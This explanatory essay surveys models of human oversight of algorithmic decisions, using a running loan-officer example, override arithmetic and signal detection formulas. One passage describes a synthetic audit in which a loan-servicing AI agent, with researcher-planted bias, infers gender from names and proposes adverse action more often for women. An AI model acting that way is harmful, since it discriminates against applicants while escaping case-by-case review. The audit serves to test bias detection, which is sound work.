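# Human judgement in algorithmic decisions and audits: the main models and their limits

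## What does it mean to put a person in the loop?

Organisations that use algorithms to help make decisions about people, in lending, criminal justice, medicine or welfare, usually keep a person involved, an arrangement commonly called a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, count human oversight among the most popular proposals for dealing with bias, discrimination and unclear accountability in such systems, but complain that its advocates rarely explain how it would work.

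The phrase "in the loop" is unclear partly because people work with algorithms in two different places. The decision loop consists of the steps that settle one case with an algorithm's help, including any human approval or correction. The audit loop is the repeated cycle of testing a system over many cases, judging the results and acting on them. A loan officer who signs off an application works in the decision loop, while an auditor who reviews a year of applications works in the audit loop.

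### One loan, then ten thousand

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a year. A statistical model fitted to the lender's past loans recommends approving or refusing each one, and a loan officer then decides. 1,000 of the recommendations are wrong, either to approve someone who will not repay or to refuse someone who would have. Nobody at the lender knows this figure, because defaults on approved loans appear in the accounts only months or years later, and the lender never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid.

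Suppose a woman who runs a bakery applies for a loan. The model uses her income, debts and repayment history to estimate her chance of default, compares the estimate with a cut-off set by the lender, and displays "refuse". The loan officer sees the recommendation and the file, and can ring the applicant. When she does, she learns that last year's drop in income came from two months of building work, which the model has no field for. The officer can let the refusal stand or override it, which means making a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Neither choice changes the model, so the next shopkeeper with building work will get the same "refuse".

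At the end of the year an auditor pulls the log of all 10,000 cases, which shows what the model recommended, what the officers decided and how the approved loans are doing. She notices that self-employed applicants with one bad quarter account for a large share of the refusals, and that most of those whom officers approved against the model's advice are repaying. The officers picked those borrowers, so their record makes the whole group look somewhat safer than it is. She takes this to the managers responsible for the model. They may retrain it, move the cut-off or do nothing, and next year's log will give her some idea whether any change helped.

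Some faults are visible only across many decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) demonstrates one with an artificial log of 6,000 loan accounts. In its scenario, an AI agent services the loans and proposes measures such as freezing an account, and a person reviews about 300 proposals a day. The lender holds no record of gender, but the agent guesses it from names. It proposes adverse action on 36.9 per cent of the accounts it takes to be women's and 31.2 per cent of those it takes to be men's. Since the two groups might differ in risk, the audit compares accounts within the same tenth of the risk scale, and an average gap of 6.0 percentage points remains. The researchers planted this bias, so the exercise shows that the test can detect a known fault but doesn't measure how common the fault is. Still, it is hard to see how the reviewer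 could have found the bias, because each proposal might look reasonable on its own.

| | Decision loop | Audit loop |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One application | A pattern across many applications |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | At intervals, after decisions have taken effect |
| Information | The full file and perhaps the applicant, but little view of the other 9,999 cases | Logs, repayment outcomes and rates by group, but little about anyone's circumstances |
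| Power | To change this decision | To get the model changed, restricted or withdrawn |

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make nearly the same distinction in a framework from a 2025 research seminar. In real-time oversight, a person halts, modifies or overrides individual outputs. In systemic oversight, people watch the system over many tasks and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain it. They add a third layer, in which compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. They also describe communication between the layers. For example, an officer who keeps seeing the same odd refusal can report it to the people who can change the model, so that what she learned about building work helps more than one bakery.

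Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the test is whether somebody can intervene before the output takes effect, however much time has passed. If the lender holds Monday's letters for a review on Tuesday, the reviewer is still in the decision loop. If the letters left on Monday, Tuesday's review can improve the handling of later applications, but the refusals have already taken effect. This is why the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, puts real-time oversight first. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes such oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, since the operator can still prevent harm to the person concerned. That is right for the baker, but for later applicants, a correction to the model may matter more than careful review by any number of officers.

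### In, on and over the loop

Even within the decision loop, the person can hold different positions. A human in the loop takes part in each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch, and distinguish them by what happens when the person does nothing. The loan officer is in the loop if the letters wait while she is at lunch, and on the loop if they go out without her.

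The difference can come from a small software change that is easy to miss. Baum and Laux point to a well-known scale of levels of automation from 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it no longer needs approval and goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. At the lender, this would mean replacing a button marked "send" with a notice that the letter leaves in an hour unless somebody objects.

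In Darapaneni and colleagues' terms, a person over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its aggregate performance. At the lender this might be a credit committee that decides whether to use the model, the largest loan it can be used for, and the cut-off. The EU's ethics guidelines of 2019, as quoted in AIwire's *EU Promotes ‘Human-Centric’ AI* (2019), list a similar position, "human-in-command", alongside the other two. datacraft's *Human oversight*, a guide with definitions modelled on the EU's, explains it as overseeing the system and its implications and choosing when and how to use it. Most of this work belongs to the audit loop. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the positions, with a person over the loop to approve deployment, one on the loop to monitor, and one in the loop for large sums or vulnerable people.

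Usage is not settled. Baum and Laux extend "on the loop" to periodic review after the fact, which they call asynchronous, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows their usage for a system that people review at intervals. The narrower sense, watching a system live, is easier to distinguish from "in the loop".

Whether a person is "in the loop" depends on which process one means. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for dropping the phrase from military policy, gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. Similarly, a loan officer is in the loop of granting a loan but outside the loop of producing a credit score, so a lender that wants to look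 careful can choose whichever description suits it.

DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement. An officer who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop, but she is not providing human oversight if that term means assigned monitoring of an AI system, with the power to intervene, to reduce harm. Baum and Laux go further and treat oversight as always an on-the-loop role. On their view, an officer who must sign every decision and also guard against the model's failures has two jobs, which may conflict. This warning seems useful even for readers who find the classification too strict.

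In practice, requiring human approval still seems to be the norm. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, reports that nearly all interviewees agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected people to move onto the loop. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows.

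### Three traditions behind one phrase

Some of the disagreement about the human in the loop comes from the phrase's history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the person has a different task in each.

In aviation and process control, the loop is a physical circuit. Sensors send readings to a controller, which drives motors or valves, and the sensors then measure the result. DiNapoli cites M.J. Pedelty's 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which already divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues later drew the circuit with a human supervisor who could monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. The supervisor's task is to prevent harm when the automation goes wrong, which takes sustained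 attention, an accurate picture of what the machine is doing, and enough skill to take over quickly. Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" concern whether people keep that skill. As Wilson and colleagues point out, specialists in this field also use "out of the loop" for an operator who has lost track of the situation. In that sense, a person can be out of the loop while holding the controls.

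With weapons, the person's role is mainly to authorise an action and answer for it, and fast reactions and good eyesight are secondary. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. With a human-on-the-loop weapon, an operator can override what the robot does. Civilian discussions often overlook the report's qualification that a weapon under very limited supervision is effectively out of the loop, even if a diagram shows a person overseeing it. The demand for speed, however, favours less human control. DiNapoli quotes a US general who told senators in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from "in" to "on" the loop to act "at the speed of relevance".

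In machine learning, a person in the loop is someone who supplies labels and feedback. In active learning, for example, the system repeatedly selects the training examples about which it is most uncertain, and an annotator labels them. The annotator doesn't decide anyone's case. Her answers go into the next version of the model, and above all she needs to be accurate and consistent. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a true loop, since the output returns to change the system, but add that nobody designs such loops to provide oversight.

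Our loan officer may have all three tasks at once. She should stop harmful letters, her signature authorises the loan, and if the lender retrains its model on past decisions, her overrides become training data. These tasks sometimes call for different behaviour. If she waives a rule for a recently widowed applicant, her decision may be humane and defensible as an authorisation, but it is a confusing training example because the model has no field for the reason.

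Wilson and colleagues draw the harsher conclusion from this history that "loop" is the wrong metaphor for a deployed decision system. Information comes in from many sources, a decision goes out, and nothing routinely travels back. This objection is largely correct for the decision loop, since the baker's refusal does not return to the model and the steps that follow it come to an end. The term fits the audit loop better, provided that somebody acts on the findings.

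### When the person's decision is what counts

All three traditions start with the machine and add a person to help it, whereas Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, start with the person and add a model. They use "algorithm in the loop" to mean a decision that a person makes with a model's advice, and they argue that researchers, who usually evaluate the model's decision, should evaluate the person's. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them written profiles of criminal defendants or loan applicants. The participants predicted how likely each defendant was to miss trial or be rearrested before it, or how likely each applicant was to default. Some also saw a model's prediction.

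The change of focus reveals effects that a test of the model alone would miss. In the experiments on pretrial release, when the model's score suggested a higher risk than participants would otherwise have predicted, it moved their predictions 25.9 per cent more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. That disparity arose in how people used the score. As Green and Chen acknowledge, the participants were paid online workers, not judges or loan officers, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The method still applies, so to learn how the lender's model affects applicants, one has to look at what officers decide after seeing its output.

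Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite signs that it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were incorrect, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were affected too. At the lender, an officer with automation bias would read about the building work but still follow the system's recommendation to refuse.

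Appropriate reliance means following the algorithm when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. The lender's officers would do this by overriding the 1,000 wrong recommendations and leaving the other 9,000 alone. The lender cannot check this by counting overrides. If the officers overrode 1,000 recommendations at random, they would on average correct 100 errors and reverse 900 sound recommendations. The lender would then end the year with 1,800 wrong decisions, compared with 1,000 if the officers had always followed the model.

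## What is the person expected to contribute?

If the lender could learn which overrides were right, it would know how well its officers catch the model's errors. But it may have hired them for other reasons too, such as hearing applicants out or having somebody to answer for each refusal. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, that policymakers who require a person in the loop rarely explain what they want that person to do. Until they do, nobody can tell whether adding the person has achieved anything.

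### Nine roles

The article identifies nine roles that a policymaker might want a person to fill. The list is illustrative, and one person often fills several roles at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the system's decisions | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses them |
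| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it breaks down | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that people can accept or contest | An official explains to a prisoner why the board refused parole |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | A person makes a significant decision about someone, whom an automated decision might reduce to a data record |
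| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A doctor who has the final say over software's advice also carries the responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | A reviewer's presence ticks a box, whether or not she reviews anything |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A person must approve each trade in a market where algorithms trade at high frequency |
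| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Fighter pilots resist the idea that drones can replace them |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result |

The corrective role covers three tasks. Error correction means fixing an output that is factually wrong. Situational correction means adjusting an output that would suit most people but not this one, as with the baker's building work. Bias correction means counteracting a pattern that conflicts with social values, even where the output is statistically accurate. Crootof and colleagues suggest that lawmakers in the EU and Colorado may have had bias in mind when they required people to verify facial recognition matches, since the technology makes more mistakes with Black women than with White men. A reviewer who sees one case at a time is poorly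 placed to correct bias.

One example of missing error correction comes from Michigan, where the unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for fraud. The system accused claimants and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that they often did not check. If they didn't answer, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of the accusations that a person had reviewed. Review probably helped, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with, and the reviewers still let through many false accusations.

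The roles require different things of the person, and several have nothing to do with accuracy. A loan officer must be able to change the result if her role is to correct errors. If she has to justify a refusal honestly, she needs to understand why the model recommended it, but she doesn't need the power to reverse it. She only needs to be present if her role is to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone who takes on legal and moral liability without having had any real ability to affect the outcome. When such a person also shields the technology and the people who built or bought it, she is a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

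They give the example of the US destroyer *John McCain*, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to building a modified version of the same system and installing it on its destroyers. The captain chose to use manual mode, so he was not powerless in the way a pure liability sponge is. But the people who had designed and bought the system were arguably better able to prevent the accident.

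### Using a model's advice well

Some of the models start from correction and describe what good performance would look like. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) proposes three principles for people who make predictions, or decisions based on predictions, with an algorithm's help.

Their accuracy principle is that people should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it. This is a fairly low bar. Suppose the lender's officers make 1,200 wrong decisions a year with the model's advice and would make 1,500 without it. They satisfy the principle, even though the lender would make only 1,000 by following the model every time.

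Under the reliability principle, people should also accurately evaluate their own performance and the algorithm's, and adjust their use of the algorithm to its accuracy and errors. An officer who knew that she was good at judging seasonal businesses and poor at judging other businesses would know when to trust herself. Green and Chen give two further reasons for this principle. First, an officer who can't spot errors may serve some groups worse than others, because algorithms tend to make errors in marginal cases and datasets often represent minority groups less well. Second, people who can't evaluate a decision may feel less responsible for it.

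By "fairness" they mean that a person's use of the algorithm should not be biased by race, gender or similar characteristics. This requirement applies to the officer, separately from any requirement on the model. If she rang male applicants to ask about a bad quarter but let the refusals of women stand, the lender would be treating women worse, even if each of her overrides was correct and the model treated men and women identically.

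In Green and Chen's experiments, participants reliably met only the accuracy principle. Green and Chen present their three principles as a starting point and acknowledge that a just procedure should also be consistent, correctable and ethical. The principles are still useful because they can be measured. A lender could test its officers against all three, but would struggle to measure whether an officer had shown an applicant respect.

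### What an overseer needs

How well a person performs depends partly on the position the organisation puts them in. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main objective of oversight is to reduce risk, and identify four conditions an overseer must meet to do so.

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The form depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only what they call a pseudo-option.
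- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. The overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would follow if she did. She can be unsure about some of this as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk.
- Self-control means that she can choose any of the courses of action open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
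- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. An overseer of university admissions who is racist, and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly, may have the other three conditions but makes the risk worse.

Sterz and colleagues count an overseer as effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. They argue that the first three are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much a given setting requires.

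The analysis is conceptual, so it identifies what to look for without establishing that people can achieve it. Most of the difficulty seems to lie in epistemic access. To know enough, the loan officer needs some way of telling that the model is wrong about the baker, and a lender would want to know whether its officers have one. The lender can quickly give her an override button, but it may have no way of giving her that knowledge.

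An officer who has four seconds per file and no access to the reasons for a score lacks at least one of the conditions for moral responsibility, even if her signature is on the letter. The lender may still be able to hold her liable, since legal definitions of responsibility differ from the moral one. Some evidence suggests that overseers see their responsibility similarly. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This is evidence about how people perceive their responsibility, and they could be mistaken.

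Of the four conditions, intentions are the one interface designers can influence least. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the conditions to the design of overseers' work, acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. It suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely.

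### Oversight as an organisation's job

One overseer will rarely have enough knowledge and power to deal with every risk. Gaube and colleagues build on the four conditions but spread the work over an organisation. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, the definition excludes a colleague who happens to notice a mistake. The organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it.

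Their framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the rules and procedures around them. The oversight layer contains the job of overseeing, the people who do it, any technology that supports them, and the way their work is organised.

Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for acute bleeding in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Radiologists or emergency doctors interpret the scans with its help and decide what to do. All of this belongs to the task layer, as do the hospital's clinical protocols and IT systems. The main risks are a missed bleed, a delayed diagnosis and an unnecessary intervention.

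In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers check whether the tool's behaviour drifts over time. Software records the diagnoses and flags possible mistakes. The layer also includes the time the hospital sets aside for reviewing outputs and the ways front-line radiologists can reach their senior colleague.

Suppose the tool begins to miss small bleeds in elderly patients. The framework divides the response into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and people go through these steps at different levels:

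1. In real-time oversight, a radiologist notices a bleed that the tool has missed, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool and corrects the report.
2. In systemic oversight, a safety officer sees on a dashboard that misses are increasing and considers the clinical consequences. A governance committee then limits the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and informs the supplier.
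3. In compliance oversight, a compliance officer uses patients' reports to require the hospital to have the model retrained.

The radiologist appears in both layers, since she uses the tool to make a diagnosis and also watches it for errors. Gaube and colleagues allow this because their framework describes roles, and one person can hold more than one. Baum and Laux are less permissive because they see deciding and overseeing as separate jobs.

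They also distinguish three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the one before. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the tool crashes, the radiologist reads the scan without it, so she needs to know what is going on and still be able to read scans. In error detection, she has to notice when a tool that appears to be working gives a wrong answer, and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires her to rely on the tool appropriately enough that the two together outperform either alone, which researchers call complementarity. Only this aim fully accounts for the harm an overseer can do by intervening. It may also be hard to reach. Green and Chen cite earlier experiments in which people with an algorithm's advice still did worse than the algorithm.

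Catching even one missed bleed takes several steps. The radiologist has to have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. A hospital whose radiologists miss errors could use this list to work out why, since better training won't help if the information never reached the screen.

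Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting oversight, and teams from their group filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The exercise suggests that specialists can apply the template in different fields. They didn't test whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

### Whose values?

So far, the person has been judged against an outside standard, either a correct diagnosis or a known risk that the overseer should reduce. But a lender also has to make choices that accuracy alone can't settle. A stricter cut-off for approving loans prevents some defaults but turns away more people who would have repaid, so someone has to decide how many of those refusals are acceptable to prevent one default.

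Iyad Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives this task to society. A 2019 review, *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, summarises the proposal as a social contract between the people with a stake in an algorithmic system, who vote on or negotiate its trade-offs and can hold its developers accountable. The review's examples include a feature of self-driving cars that makes pedestrians safer but passengers less safe, and a feature that reduces privacy but increases public safety. Rahwan writes that institutions and tools should let people "program, debug, and monitor the algorithmic social contract". People would first decide what the system should do, then check whether it does it, and change it if it doesn't.

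In lending, this might mean a public decision on which data a credit model may use, or on how large a gap in approval rates between districts is tolerable. The person contributes values as a member of the public and may never see a loan file. The advantage is that neither the lender nor an individual officer would decide such questions alone. However, the proposal works only if people can reach some agreement and engineers can translate it into a model. Voting also has the familiar weakness that the majority might accept a system that works badly for a minority, such as self-employed applicants.

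Even if those in charge agree on a set of values, the people who make the final decisions may not apply them. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a strategic decision-maker, who introduces the algorithm to pursue a long-term goal, from a practical decision-maker, who reviews its recommendations and makes the final decision in each case. In the paper's example, an employment service uses an algorithm to predict each jobseeker's chances of finding work from features such as age, gender and care duties, and to recommend whether to fund training. A caseworker then decides. The politicians or managers who introduced the algorithm may want to reduce unemployment across the country, or to encourage certain groups to gain qualifications, but the caseworker may not know this or may disagree. Economists call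 this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has different interests or information.

Tschiatschek and colleagues describe the strategic decision-maker as choosing the algorithm *A* that maximises

*F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)*

Here *g* measures how well the algorithm achieves the main objective. Each *ρ* is a statistic about society, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each weight *w* reflects how much the strategic decision-maker cares about it. For the lender, *g* might be profit, and one *ρ* might be the gap in approval rates between two districts, which would have a negative weight.

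If practical decision-makers can override without limit, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the result, because they could ignore the algorithm altogether. Even limiting overrides to a small share of cases may not be enough. Suppose model A scores 100 on the lender's combined measure and model B scores 95. Officers may override up to 5 per cent of recommendations, and in the worst case their overrides would reduce A's score to 85 and B's to 90. A lender that compares the models alone will choose A, although B might leave it better off after overrides. The researchers suggest one cautious rule, which is to pick the algorithm with the best result under the worst overrides officers could make.

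They illustrate the problem with a simulation on a well-known dataset of 506 Boston housing records. A model classified homes as above or below the median value, and the researchers penalised it for decisions that correlated with the proportion of Black residents or with the property tax rate. A wide range of weights on these two penalties led to decisions that differed in at most 1 per cent of cases, or about five records. So somebody who can change even 1 per cent of decisions may be able to move the system from one set of values to another.

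In another test, the simulated practical decision-makers corrected some of the model's recommendations to match the true answers. Accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.55, but the penalty relating to Black residents also rose, from 6.65 to 7.99. These corrections made the overall outcome less fair by the strategic decision-maker's standard because the data reflected bias. The numbers are weak evidence, since no people took part, the standard errors on the two penalties are nearly 0.6 each, and an accuracy of 0.45 is worse than chance when about half the homes fall on each side of the median. But the argument doesn't depend on them. If a lender has decided to accept somewhat more risk in a district it used to neglect, an officer who refuses every risky applicant there undoes that policy, even if her predictions are good.

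Officers who mean well and fully agree on values still face a coordination problem, because each sees only part of the population. Suppose a lender wants to approve men and women at equal rates. Its northern branch approves 70 per cent of both, and its southern branch 40 per cent of both, so each branch appears to have met the goal. But if four-fifths of the men apply in the north and four-fifths of the women in the south, the lender approves 64 per cent of men and 46 per cent of women overall. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest giving practical decision-makers running statistics on everyone's decisions.

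In their model, the values to realise are those of the strategic decision-maker, who should also have power over long-term goals. That seems reasonable when an elected government has set the goals. It is less convincing when the goal is a lender's profit, because a loan officer who bends the policy to help an applicant might be doing what the public would want from a human in the loop. Sterz and colleagues' requirement of fitting intentions leaves the same uncertainty, since an intention can fit the employer's idea of the role but not the applicant's.

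### One officer, several roles

Organisations often combine roles without asking whether one person can fill them all. Suppose a loan officer has to settle 40 applications in an eight-hour day, and reading a file properly takes her 8 minutes. Reading all 40 leaves her 160 minutes, enough for 20-minute telephone calls to only eight of the 16 applicants the model has recommended refusing.

If the officer's role is to correct errors, she should ring the eight applicants whose files look most doubtful. If she must also give everyone a hearing before a refusal, she has to ring all 16. That takes 320 minutes and leaves her 4 minutes to read each file, so she will probably miss errors she would otherwise have caught. If the lender has promised every applicant a same-day answer, she can't leave any of the work until the next day. Unless the lender hires a second officer or relaxes its promise, she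 will have to decide which role to neglect, and managers may never learn what she chose.

Accountability can also conflict with correction. A lender might require a written explanation for each override but none for following the model. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to explain themselves may make overseers more attentive, but that having to file a report may also discourage them from overriding outputs. The consequences for the loan officer are uneven too. If she approves the baker against the model's advice and the baker defaults, the loss appears in the accounts next to her name, but if she lets the refusal stand, nobody will find out whether the baker would have repaid. An officer who wants to avoid blame will therefore let too many refusals stand.

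Attention to individuals can also make it harder to treat like cases alike. The baker benefited because somebody rang her, but another applicant with the same income and building work may not have been called. Crootof and colleagues warn that if tailoring becomes the default, a system loses much of the consistency that was a reason to use an algorithm.

The stated role can hide the real one. Professionals who want to protect their jobs can argue that the system needs them to catch its errors, which Crootof and colleagues say may well be true at present. But hiding the real aim can keep alternatives from being considered. If the real concern is errors, a regulator might do better to demand a more accurate model, even if some jobs are lost. If the concern is jobs, people should be able to debate openly whether protecting them is worth the drawbacks. Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators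 to state the intended role or make designers state it, though they expect few designers to admit that they want a liability sponge. Designers who defend their account well would face lighter scrutiny, and those who refuse to give one would be fined.

Dividing the roles between several people eases some of these conflicts, but it can create new gaps. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound and non-native English lead to transcription errors, which can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager must check whether each applicant's score is usable, but also answers to a group leader for filling the post quickly. The completed template lists the limited time for these checks as a risk. A technician watches for problems at group level, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Yet when the researchers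 wrote down who was responsible for what, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two of the designated overseers.

The six models compare as follows.

| Model | Where the person stands | Expected contribution | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | In the loop, deciding with a model's prediction | Predictions that are more accurate than unaided ones, with calibrated and unbiased use of the model | She can judge her own accuracy and the model's, and responds to its advice in the same way for every group |
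| Crootof and colleagues | Usually in the loop, though someone in an interface role may only appear to be | One or more of nine roles, from correcting errors to taking the blame | Somebody has stated the role and given her the abilities and authority that it requires |
| Sterz and colleagues | Supervising a system, with influence over single outputs or over its settings | Lower risk | She has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions |
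| Gaube and colleagues | In a real-time, systemic or compliance layer, sometimes in several | Less frequent and less severe harm, through handover, error detection or synergy | The right information reaches people who can interpret it and act, and the layers communicate |
| *Society-in-the-Loop* | Over the loop, as a member of the public | Values, in the form of choices between competing goods | People can settle the trade-offs, engineers can build them in, and the public can check the result |
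| Tschiatschek and colleagues | Over the loop as strategic decision-maker, or in it as practical decision-maker | Long-term goals from the strategic side, and knowledge of individual cases from the practical side | Each side understands the other's aims and behaviour, and practical decision-makers coordinate |

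## Can people tell when the algorithm is wrong?

A lender that employs officers to catch a model's errors assumes that they can tell its wrong recommendations from its right ones. They need to do this better than most people would guess, though not perfectly. The model is usually right, so officers have many more chances to spoil a good recommendation than to correct a bad one.

### The arithmetic of overriding

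Suppose the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer overrides a share *h* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its right ones. If the only options are to approve and to refuse, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision, and overriding a right one always gives the wrong decision. Review therefore corrects *eh* of all cases and spoils *(1 − e)f*. Accuracy rises only if it corrects more than it spoils, which means that

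*h/f > (1 − e)/e*

The lender's model is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, so the officers' overrides raise accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Suppose they override 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones. Although they are eight times as likely to override a wrong recommendation, they correct 400 decisions and spoil 450, so accuracy falls from 90 to 89.5 per cent. If they overrode only 2 per cent of the right recommendations, they would spoil 180, and accuracy would rise to 92.2 per cent.

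| Model's error rate | *h/f* must exceed | Share of right recommendations at which an officer who catches 40 per cent of errors breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

A better model makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose a model makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 1 per cent are wrong. An officer who still catches 40 per cent of the errors corrects 40 decisions, but she cancels that gain if she also overrides 40 of the 9,900 right recommendations. A lender that improves its model may therefore need to tell its officers to intervene less.

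The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If correcting one wrong decision does as much good as spoiling *k* right ones does harm, the required ratio falls by a factor of *k*. A hospital might consider a missed bleed 20 times as bad as an unnecessary second look. For a tool that wrongly clears 1 per cent of the scans it calls normal, the ratio would then fall from 99 to about 5, and fairly indiscriminate overriding could be worthwhile.

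### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two things that both affect the override rates. Sensitivity is how well the officer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Her threshold is how much evidence she wants before she overrides. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to overseers who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. The usual formulas, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also use, are

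*d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)* for sensitivity, and *c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]* for the threshold.

*H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For overrides, *H* equals *h* and *F* equals *f*.

The officers who override 40 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of right ones have a sensitivity of about 1.4. Suppose their manager tells them to be more careful, and they raise their threshold until they override only 2 per cent of right recommendations. If their sensitivity stays the same, they will override only about 25 per cent of wrong ones. Their accuracy will then be 90.7 per cent, which is better than the model alone. Being even more careful would add little, since the best threshold for these officers gives about 90.9 per cent. To reach 92.2 per cent, they would need a sensitivity of about 1.8.

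If a model is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, officers with a sensitivity of 1.4 should almost never override it. At their best threshold they would catch fewer than one of the year's 100 errors. A manager can change the threshold by instructing officers, but raising their sensitivity requires better information or more skill in using it. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as searching for cues that something is wrong, which can work only if such cues exist.

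In lending, it may be impossible to tell at the time of the decision that the algorithm is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnostic tasks, where somebody could in principle know the truth now, from prognostic tasks, which concern the future. Detecting a bleed on a brain scan is diagnostic, while predicting whether a borrower will default is prognostic. If a model correctly gives each of 100 applicants a 10 per cent chance of default and the lender approves them all, about ten will default, and the lender will count those as wrong recommendations. There may have been no way to identify those borrowers beforehand. Some of a lender's recorded errors are probably of this kind, and a loan officer could catch them only by luck.

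### Green and Chen's experiments

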